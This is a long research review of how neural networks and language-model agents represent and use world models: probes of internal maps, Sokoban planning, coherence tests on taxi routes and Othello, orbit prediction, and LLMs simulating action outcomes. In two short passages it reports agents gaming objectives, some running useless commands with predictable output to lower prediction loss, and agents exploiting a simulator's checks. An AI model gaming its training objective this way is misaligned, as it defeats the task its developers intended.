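In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed the names of fruits on a grid that the model was not shown. The prompt listed the fruits along a random walk, so each fruit was adjacent on the grid to the one before it. The prompt then gave pairs of fruits that were two steps apart in the same direction, such as "lime" and "fig", and asked for the fruit two steps in that direction from another fruit. Earlier research had found that language models fail at this task even when they represent the grid internally.

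Matsutani and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, each with its own walk, question and answer. The fruits were in different places in each example, so the model couldn't copy an answer. Performance improved in nine models from seven families. In the three models they studied most closely, which have 4 to 14 billion weights, a probe could identify which fruits were neighbours equally well with and without the examples. The examples therefore didn't improve the model's map, but they changed where the map was in its activity, so a probe trained on prompts with examples couldn't read the map correctly from prompts without them.

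To test whether the models used the map, the researchers removed it from the models' activity and compared the effect with that of removing unrelated information of the same size. Removing the map lowered the probability of the right answer more, and the difference was larger when the prompt included worked examples. A model can therefore represent a structure accurately but make little use of it, a possibility that a probe can't rule out. The worked examples also helped in other ways, such as teaching the models to eliminate unlikely answers.

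A representation of which fruits are neighbours is closer to a transition function than a representation of where Paris is, because neighbours are the fruits reachable in one step. But the grid never changes, and the walk omits the direction of each step. Matsutani and colleagues describe their finding as a representation of static structure and leave changing worlds to later work.

### Plans inside a model-free agent

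In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that, unlike Othello-GPT or a model answering questions about fruit, has to act to achieve a goal. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the puzzle impossible. The agent learned from rewards over 250 million steps and has no explicit world model, but its network performs three rounds of computation before each move. Agents of this type do better when given extra time before their first move, which suggests that they are working something out.

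Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and in which direction it would next push a box off it, if ever. The probes did far better when given the agent's internal activity than when given the puzzle itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

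The routes also changed as the agent computed. It extended several at a time, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some puzzles, the agent started with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the probes predicted its later actions more accurately, as would be expected if the agent was improving its plan.

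To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally took. They edited its activity to represent "never" on squares along the short route, and added the direction leading onto the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table compares these edits with random ones of similar size, for the agent's own path and for the path of a box.

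| Edited layer | Agent's path | Agent's path, random edit | Box's path | Box's path, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates varied widely for most random edits, but edits based on the probes succeeded much more often on average in every case. In the examples shown, the rest of the plan also changed to fit the new route. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on what it represents about its own future.

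Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing that a system uses predictions to choose its actions. The arrows for boxes represent how the agent's pushes will change the puzzle as well as where the agent will go. The evidence is weakest for evaluation, meaning that the agent picks a plan because of its predicted result. That evidence consists mainly of examples in which the agent dropped a bad route. Editing the agent's plan changed its actions, but the same would happen in an agent that merely stored its intentions. The probes also learned from the agent's later actions, so they can't show whether it represents the results of moves it rejects, as a transition function would. A more direct test would edit a predicted consequence, for example by making the agent represent a box as stuck at the end of a route, and check whether the agent abandons that route.

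*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports that the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents the best moves later in a line of play, and that in some positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations.

LeCun's contrast between two kinds of agent assumes that a system without an explicit world model can't look ahead, and these results weaken that assumption. They don't show that model-free training generally produces planning. Sokoban rewards looking ahead more than most tasks do, and the agent's network suits the game unusually well because it has one patch of activity for each square and performs repeated rounds of computation. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would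 learn to plan in a generic environment.

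## Testing whether a sequence model's picture of its world is coherent

Probes can show that a network represents the current state of its world, but not that it behaves consistently regardless of which sequence of events led to that state. Behavioural tests can check this without looking inside the network. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed two such tests for worlds with a finite number of states and no element of chance.

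### Same state, same future

Suppose the corridor has no slippery floor and moving into a wall is illegal. An agent at position 1 can reach position 2 by going right, or by going right, right and left. The same moves are legal afterwards either way, so a coherent model should allow the same continuations after both histories. Vafa and colleagues call this requirement compression.

Their other test, distinction, checks whether a model separates histories that lead to different states. Positions 2 and 3 both allow "left" and "right" as the next move, but "left, left" is legal only from position 3. A test that checks only the next move can't detect a model that confuses the two positions.

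A version of Connect-4 shows how misleading one-move tests can be. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with room is a legal choice. Suppose a program gives each column a probability of one in seven, whatever is on the board. On a board with 1,000 rows, its moves are legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full, yet it scores zero for telling boards apart.

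The compression test therefore uses long continuations. The researchers pick a state and two histories that lead to it. They have the model generate 30 continuations of one history, then check whether it also gives every move in them a probability above 1% when they follow the other history. If any move falls short, the model fails that pair. This standard is strict. If failures were independent, a model that got 98% of continuations right would still fail about 45% of pairs.

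The distinction test uses the shortest continuations that are legal after one history but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also treats as legal after only that history. Precision is the share of the continuations the model distinguishes this way that really are legal after only that history.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned taxi trips into lists of directions on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each list gave the origin, the destination and then the turns. They trained transformers to predict the next turn on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths found after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks.

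| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe identifies the intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with 10% random detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.99 or more |

All three models did badly on compression, although the first two rows suggest that they learned the city's layout. The shortest-path model even found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. On compression, the random-walk model scored 1.00 when the test covered only one move ahead and 0.50 when it used full continuations.

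The training task may explain part of the low distinction recall. A legal turn away from the destination never appears on a shortest path, so a good predictor of shortest paths gives it almost no probability. The test then counts the turn as impossible under the model, rather than just unlikely to come next.

The detour test avoids this problem. At each step, with a set probability, the researchers replaced the model's turn with another legal one and let the model continue. Routes in the shortest-path data average just under 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects roughly a third of routes. The shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell by nearly that much, from 99% to 69%, which suggests that a single unexpected turn usually made the model fail. The random-walk model still completed 74% of routes when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns.

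### Varied experience

Data from drivers who always take the shortest route contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same effect in Othello when they tested two versions of Othello-GPT, a network in which researchers had already used probes to find a representation of the board. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression, and the one trained on tournament games scored 0.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's own, the random-game model still produced legal games 97% of the time, and the tournament model only 5%.

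The random-walk model also had far more data, 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million shortest paths. But quantity doesn't seem to be the main cause, since the model trained on 31 million noisy shortest paths had an even lower compression score. Longer training on the same routes doesn't help much either. A plain transformer that Zhong and colleagues trained on the shortest paths for 30 passes scored 0.108. Training it to predict several turns ahead, with extra constraints on its latent states, raised the score only to 0.143.

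Longer training seems to help more when the data are varied. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes instead of the one that Vafa and colleagues used, and a plain transformer scored 0.65 on compression. They also trained a transformer to predict its next latent state from the current one and the next turn, much as joint-embedding models do. This raised the compression score to 0.71, and the share of routes that were valid with 75% random detours from 85% to 95%.

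The same experiment casts some doubt on compression as a measure of reliability. A model trained with another method scored 0.32 for compression, half the plain transformer's score, but handled detours slightly better, with 87% of its routes valid.

### A good map and a lost taxi

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, and it was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's picture of the city was incoherent and that random errors couldn't explain its mistakes.

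Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's internal activity and found an accurate map. Each intersection had its own pattern of activity, and the patterns identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used these patterns, the researchers replaced the one for the taxi's position with the one for another intersection one move from the destination. The model then chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% for edits that used random intersections.

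The model also represents where streets lead. Beckmann and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the eight directions to read which intersection a move in that direction would reach. At intersections left out of their training, the probes were right for 89% of legal moves, including moves the taxi didn't go on to make. This is better evidence of a transition function than the Othello experiments, because the probes could read a move's result before the move appeared in the input.

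The model keeps a separate signal for the direction of the destination, which the researchers call a compass. Removing this signal left more than 99% of turns legal, but on the longest trips the share that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. The model apparently steers towards the destination, but the experiments don't show it comparing the predicted results of different turns, so they aren't evidence of planning.

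The model fails when it loses track of the taxi's position. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a small part of the network's activity. Late in a long trip that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and the pattern for a wrong intersection can outweigh it. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not where the taxi is. Such situations made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary routes and 5.4% in a test like the one that produced the strange map, where they accounted for 57% of the departures from the real streets.

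Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories in which both histories led to the same intersection. The model represented that intersection correctly after both histories in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A model can therefore fail the test even when it represents two histories as leading to the same place, because it makes errors later in the route.

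Why the taxi is lost makes little difference to a passenger, but it affects the developer's remedy, which here might be more training on long trips. The models trained on shortest paths, however, did have poor maps. By the same measure, their patterns identified only 13% of intersections, or 17% with noisy paths.

### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. Statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" rule out arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain. Two different lists of statements are equivalent if they leave the same set. The researchers gave a model two equivalent lists and asked whether each of up to five further statements was consistent with each list. The model failed the case if any answer differed between the two lists. The table shows results for five of the models.

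| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed all three seats, but it was consistent in only 21% of cases. If its inconsistencies were independent, it would have given matching answers to about 73% of the individual questions. That rate is better than the 21% score suggests, but still poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements.

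These models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published the same test on current ones. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the best model, GPT-oss-120B, solved 69% of a mixed set of puzzles, and all the models struggled with seating arrangements. They often placed the first few people correctly and then broke an early condition. But this benchmark measures accuracy on harder puzzles, not whether a model treats equivalent descriptions alike. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer in design because it uses ordering puzzles to measure invariance as well as accuracy. Its main tests use GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and Qwen3.5 with reasoning switched off, so they don't measure how well these models do when they reason at length.

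### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Even a model that behaves coherently on its original task may not have learned anything it can reuse. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with an "inductive bias probe". They retrain the network on a few examples of a new task and examine how it generalizes, whereas the probes described so far read a network's activity. They use "world model" in a wider sense, for any rule that assigns a state to each input.

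One of their tests uses a five-position corridor where moves always succeed. The researchers labelled each position 0 or 1 at random, retrained a network on 100 labelled histories, and checked how it labelled others. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that generalizes by position should give the same label to all histories that end at the same position. The researchers tested a transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, both of which had predicted legal moves perfectly. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for treating different positions differently, while the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

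The networks tended to group states that allow the same next moves, such as positions 2, 3 and 4. Vafa and colleagues found the same tendency in Othello, where networks grouped different boards with the same legal moves. Training on next moves naturally leads to this grouping, and it can be useful. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, so when the model confused two intersections, it often still made a legal turn.

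A model can score low on this probe and still have learned something that carries over to new tasks. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, no better than an untrained one. But when the researchers then trained both to judge which colour had more discs, the model that had learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the other.

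The best-known experiment concerns planets. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect. They then retrained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor. To find out which law they followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance has no effect at all. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

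A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the positions contain almost no information about m₁, and the force can't be calculated from them alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true force values for each test orbit, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again the search didn't find Newton's law.

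In a small additional test, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them. Most of their predictions of the force at the other moments were poor, although their training text surely included Newton's law. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models first had to work out which law applied. All three models date from 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

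### Smoother inputs and a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the transformer's failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the task. One cause was tokenization, the conversion of inputs into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. A linear probe for the coordinates reached an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out distances or a force that depends on them.

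In a simpler experiment, Liu and colleagues measured how the error in this learned map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate.

Using the coordinates directly as numbers avoided the problem, but small errors compounded in rollouts until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits more accurately than the version with bins.

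Even then, the network didn't learn Newton's law when it was given the last 100 positions. Probes could read the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When the network was given only the last two positions, probes could read the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, because it fits a curve to past positions and extends it, and the second Newtonian.

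The mathematics of motion helps explain the switch. For short time steps, the next position is approximately

xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + a(xₜ) Δt²,

where Δt is the length of a step and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions has to work out this bend to predict well, so it has to calculate the force or something equivalent. Liu and colleagues also kept the sun's mass the same in every simulation, which made the acceleration depend only on the planet's position. They had simplified the problem until Newton's method was nearly the only one available.

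Some of their changes, smoother inputs and noisy training, are ordinary engineering that a designer might try without knowing Newton's laws. With those changes alone, the transformer learned ellipses, which describe orbits accurately and coherently. This is evidence against the view that transformers can learn only a patchwork of unrelated rules. But it supports the main claim of Vafa and colleagues, that a model can predict very well without learning the law that produced the data.

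The short memory is different because it builds in the knowledge that two positions are enough. It also made predictions less accurate, so a designer who judged the network by its predictions would have rejected it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for, in this case forces. Their result therefore shows that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces when a designer who knows the law sets up the task, but not that it would discover them unaided.

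More varied data might make the designer's knowledge less important. If an asteroid knocked a planet off course, a curve fitted to the planet's last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one, while a prediction based on force would be right again after two new positions. Training on disturbed orbits could reward a network for learning the force, much as training on random walks led to a better street map than training on shortest paths did.

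## Language models as predictors of what an action will do

Researchers can test more directly how well a language model predicts the effects of an action by describing the current state of a small world, naming an action and asking for the next state. They don't have to examine the network's internal activity or draw inferences from the routes it generates.

### One action at a time

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-4 could predict the effects of actions in 31 text games about everyday science. The model received an action and a list of all the objects and their properties, and had to write the updated list. The researchers separated the direct effects of an action from the changes that then happen on their own. If a player turns on a tap above a cup, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the cup then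 fills on its own.

When something changed, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the direct effects and at most 49.7% of the environment's changes. When it had to predict both at once, its best score was 59.9%. It did well on properties that are either on or off, and made most of its mistakes on those that require arithmetic, common sense or science, such as temperature. Four of the paper's authors took the same test on five games where GPT-4 did poorly. They averaged 80% and GPT-4 averaged 49%, but they had chosen the examples so that GPT-4 would be right about half the time.

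*From Word to World* tested models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, on household chores, school science experiments, text adventures and online shopping. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the environment's response.

| Model | Chores | Science | Adventures | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% | 9% | 46% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% | 66% |
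| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on transitions | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

Three examples can't teach a model how a household works. They mostly show it how the environment words its replies, so the low scores without examples probably reflect unfamiliar wording as much as missing knowledge. In the last row, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, predicted the two simplest worlds almost perfectly after training on tens of thousands of recorded sessions.

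*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) introduced a harder test, with 2,170 situations taken from real sessions in which AI agents used command lines, searched the web, edited software and operated phones. Each model predicted what the agent would see next, and GPT-5.2 rated the prediction against what really happened. GPT-5.2 graded strictly on anything the model could have worked out, such as the contents of a file it had already seen, but accepted any plausible value for details that nobody could predict, such as the number a computer assigns to a running program.

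GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 57.8. A large Qwen model that the team trained to predict such outcomes averaged 58.7, up from 54.7 before that training. These scores are ratings, not percentages of correct predictions. The team built both the benchmark and the winning model, though two other judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. Stronger models have come out since.

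Web search was by far the hardest setting, with a best score of 37.8, compared with 68.5 for software engineering. Predicting search results requires knowledge of what is on the web, which is knowledge of the environment's state more than of what searching does. When the session so far contains the relevant facts, models can reason through several steps. In one example, an agent requested data from a local web server and passed the reply to a program that formats it. The model inferred that the software needed to run the server was missing, so the server had never started, the request would fail silently, and the formatter would receive nothing. It then predicted the specific error message the formatter prints in that case.

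### Many actions in a row

Wang and colleagues calculated that a simulator with 59.9% accuracy would be right for ten steps in a row less than 1% of the time. The calculation treats every step as hard and every error as enough to make the task fail. *From Word to World* instead measured how simulation errors affected task success. An agent carried out a task inside the language model's simulation, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start.

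With the trained Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator, this ratio averaged 0.96 for chores, 0.91 for science and 0.92 for adventures, so its rollouts were usable over whole tasks. The ratio for shopping was 0.67, mainly because the simulator had to invent the shop's search results. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

However, the ratio can make a simulator look more reliable than it is. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 50.0% of the simulated science tasks, but in only 36.6% when the researchers replayed its actions in the actual environment. Its normal success rate was 36.8%, so the ratio was 0.99. Yet more than a quarter of its simulated successes failed when replayed, so a planner that relied on the simulation would have badly overestimated its chance of success.

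The simulator was also less reliable for agents that behaved unlike the one in its training data. In one science experiment, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's sessions had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which often did things that GPT-4o wouldn't. Replacing three-quarters of the training data with other agents' sessions raised the ratio to 0.81. Varied training data had a similar effect on the models of Manhattan's streets.

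*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that a high exact-match score doesn't guarantee that an agent would make the same decision after reading the predicted text as it would after reading the real text. A predicted shop page might match the real one except for the price, which is the detail that determines whether the agent buys. Another page might be worded differently throughout but lead to the same purchase.

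### Training on what programs do

Computer programs are a convenient source of transitions, because a computer can run them and record every step. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, used such records to train Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights. The state is the set of values that the program's variables hold, and the action is the next line of code. For a short program that adds 2 to a total and then multiplies the total by 3, a record might contain these steps:

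| Variables before | Line that runs | Variables after |
|---|---|---|
| none | total = 0 | total = 0 |
| total = 0 | total = total + 2 | total = 2 |
| total = 2 | total = total * 3 | total = 6 |

The team recorded more than 120 million Python functions this way. Ordinary code contains only the middle column, so a model trained on code alone has to infer the other two. On a standard set of short programs, the trained Code World Model predicted about 97% of the intermediate states exactly and 88% of the final results.

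To find out what the records contributed, the team trained smaller models, each with 8 billion weights, on the same amount of data in different mixtures. All three models in the table also trained on records of how programmers changed code on GitHub.

| Additional data | Predicts a program's output | Fixes real software bugs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Records of running programs | 73.9% | 18.4% |
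| Those records and agents' sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on the records of running programs made the model far better at predicting what code does but no better at repairing it. A model that has learned a transition function may not use it, and a lack of that knowledge may not have been what limited its repairs. Training on the agents' sessions did improve repairs, but the sessions contain the agents' actions as well as the results, so the model may have learned from the actions.

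Models can also work out what a program does without special training on execution records, if they can reason first. Code World Model predicted 94.3% of final results correctly when it reasoned in ordinary language, compared with 87.7% when it predicted the variables line by line, though reasoning took more than twice as many tokens. On a test of whether a program ever stops, Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, an ordinary language model of the same size, both scored about 94% when they could reason.

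### Learning to act and to predict together

When a language agent fails at a task, a single reward at the end teaches it little beyond the fact that it failed, even if it saw dozens of informative error messages on the way. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, added a second objective for agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Training minimizes

L = L_actions + λ L_outcomes.

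The first term is the usual reinforcement learning loss. The second is the average of −log p over the tokens the terminal printed, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token based on the preceding ones. The model already processes these tokens to choose its next command, so predicting them adds almost no computation.

They trained each model with and without the second term, and tested it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times each.

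| Starting model | Successes without prediction | Successes with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12 of 445 (2.7%) | 23 of 445 (5.2%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 of 445 (5.2%) | 48 of 445 (10.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B after 15,000 expert demonstrations | 34 of 445 (7.6%) | 35 of 445 (7.9%) |

Success doubled for the first two models, though from a very low base. The model that had already learned from an expert's sessions gained almost nothing on this benchmark, but it improved from 63.5% to 73.1% on easier tasks like those in its training.

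Reinforcement learning without the second term raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on those easier tasks from 34.2% to 54.9% but barely changed how well the model predicted a terminal's output. Rising success on a set of tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent's world model is improving. The agent may instead have learned to use knowledge it already had, or it may have picked up better habits.

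The two objectives can also conflict, because an agent can make its predictions more accurate by choosing actions whose results are easy to predict. With λ at 0.05 both objectives improved, but at 0.2 some agents settled into running useless commands with predictable output.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that much of what an agent sees is unpredictable. A shop page is full of product names and serial numbers that no model could guess. Under the usual loss, training pushes a token's score up with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A serial number with a probability of 1% therefore gets a push of 0.99 and crowds out more useful lessons. The paper's method changes the push to p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 for the same token. It also reduces the weight on prediction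 as the agent becomes more successful.

For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the method raised the success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% on household chores and from 60.6% to 68.6% on shopping. A model with 7 billion weights gained 3 and 4 percentage points, respectively. Neither model has to predict anything when it acts, so acting takes no more computation than before. Part of the benefit may come from a better internal representation, as it did for MR.Q, the game and robotics agent that learns to predict but never plans.

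*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports broader gains from training a model first on prediction alone. After that training, and with no other, the model's score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 64.5% to 67.9% on a set of real software bugs, and from 53.6% to 64.9% on a test of everyday computer work that the prediction training hadn't covered. But these gains are measured against the same model before the extra training, so extra reinforcement learning on some other kind of reasoning might have helped too. The comparisons for the two joint methods are fairer, because both versions of each agent went through the same reinforcement learning.

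### Imagining a result before acting

A language model that predicts the consequences of actions can serve as a planner's simulator. In 2023, Hao and colleagues introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), in which one language model both proposes actions and predicts the state each would produce. A tree search like MuZero's then looks for the best sequence. On block-stacking puzzles, the weaker model LLaMA-33B using RAP produced correct plans about a third more often than GPT-4 did when reasoning step by step. The drawback is that RAP needs a separate prediction for every branch of the tree.

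Researchers soon applied the idea to web agents. Two early examples, WebDreamer and WMA, use a language model to predict what page would follow a click before choosing whether to click. This is most useful when a click can't be undone.

Suppose an agent has to buy a blue cotton shirt in medium for under $30. It has found a suitable shirt, and clicking "Buy now" will end the task. Before clicking, it queries the simulator for the likely result. The simulator's input includes the whole session, in which the agent never selected a size, so the simulator predicts that the purchase will fail. The agent goes back, selects medium and queries the simulator again. This time the simulator predicts success, and the agent buys the shirt.

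*From Word to World* tested this procedure with different limits on the number of checks. The table shows the share of shopping tasks that four of the agents completed.

| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

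Checking helped every agent, but the strongest two gained at most a few points, some of which may be due to chance. Each check requires another run of the simulator, and more checks weren't always better. One reason may be that an agent that keeps searching until a purchase passes the simulator's check will sometimes stop at one that shouldn't have passed, which is a mild form of model exploitation. The researchers suggest a different reason, which is that repeated checks move the session further from the simulator's training data.

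An accurate simulator helps an agent only if the agent knows how to use it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models that accept images and text the option of testing an action in an exact copy of the environment. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Because the copy always predicted correctly, the experiment tested how well the models used predictions separately from how well they could make them. Most of the models did slightly worse on average when they had the simulator, though the GPT-5 family was an exception. Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, while others called it often but misread the results or failed to compare alternatives. The newest of these models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

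Recent agents can also predict what an action will do within their own written reasoning, without a separate simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes an agent that had to set up a mail server so that messages to a mailing list would reach the program that manages the list. The server rejected the messages because the recipient wasn't in its table of known recipients. Before its training on prediction, the model expected the server to work out a message's route before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routes until it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted that the server would check the recipient first and that new routes would make no difference. It added the list's addresses to the table, and the task succeeded.

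Across many such sessions, the team compared the model's written predictions with what happened next. The share that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3% with training. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, though 78% is well short of the reliability he asks for. That figure covers only the steps where the model chose to write a prediction, and those may be the easier ones. The mail server example also doesn't prove that the prediction led to the action, since nobody altered the prediction to see whether the action changed.

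Agents can also practice in a simulator, as Dreamer does. The Qwen Team trained a search agent entirely in invented worlds, with search results made up by a language model. The agent's score on a test of real web research rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same early part of training. The language model had instructions to leave out part of each answer, so the agent had to open pages and read them. The advantage may therefore come from harder practice rather than accurate simulation. In a similar experiment with office software and other tools, practice in a simulator without such instructions didn't help.

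### Learning an unfamiliar world by acting in it

A language model that predicts how a shop or a terminal will respond may rely on training text about shops and terminals. In a world with unfamiliar rules, it lacks that advantage, and the agent has to discover the transition function by acting. Zhu notes that such an agent needs its history even if it can see the whole state, since past transitions are its only evidence about the rules. Chu and colleagues treat this ability as a third level, above one-step prediction and usable rollouts. At this level, a system detects that its model has failed, collects new evidence and revises the model.

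AutumnBench, which Warrier and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses 43 small grid worlds to test whether an agent can learn how an environment works. The agent first explores a world with no goal or reward. It is then given tasks such as filling in a hidden part of a sequence, planning a route to a given state or spotting that a rule has changed. Because the agent doesn't know these tasks while exploring, it can't succeed just by learning which actions earn a reward. In the original comparison, 517 people did better than three leading models, but those models are now several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

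ARC-AGI-3, a set of short games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives players no instructions. They have to work out the controls, the rules and even what counts as winning. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so a system that wins by trying everything scores poorly. Efficiency is a reasonable sign that a player has understood the game, but a player can also win by guessing well. AutumnBench tests a world model more directly because it requires predictions as well as successful play.

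### What success at long tasks implies

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a skilled person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents did this work without help. These results don't prove that the agents have a good model of how software and experiments behave, though they may suggest it.

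How much an agent has to predict depends on whether it can try actions, see the results and undo them. Suppose a task requires twenty choices, each with three options, of which only one works. An agent that can test each choice immediately and undo it needs two tries per choice on average, or forty in all, and always succeeds without predicting anything. If the agent learns only at the end whether everything worked, guessing at random succeeds about once in 3.5 billion attempts, while picking the right option 95% of the time for each choice succeeds in about 36% of attempts.

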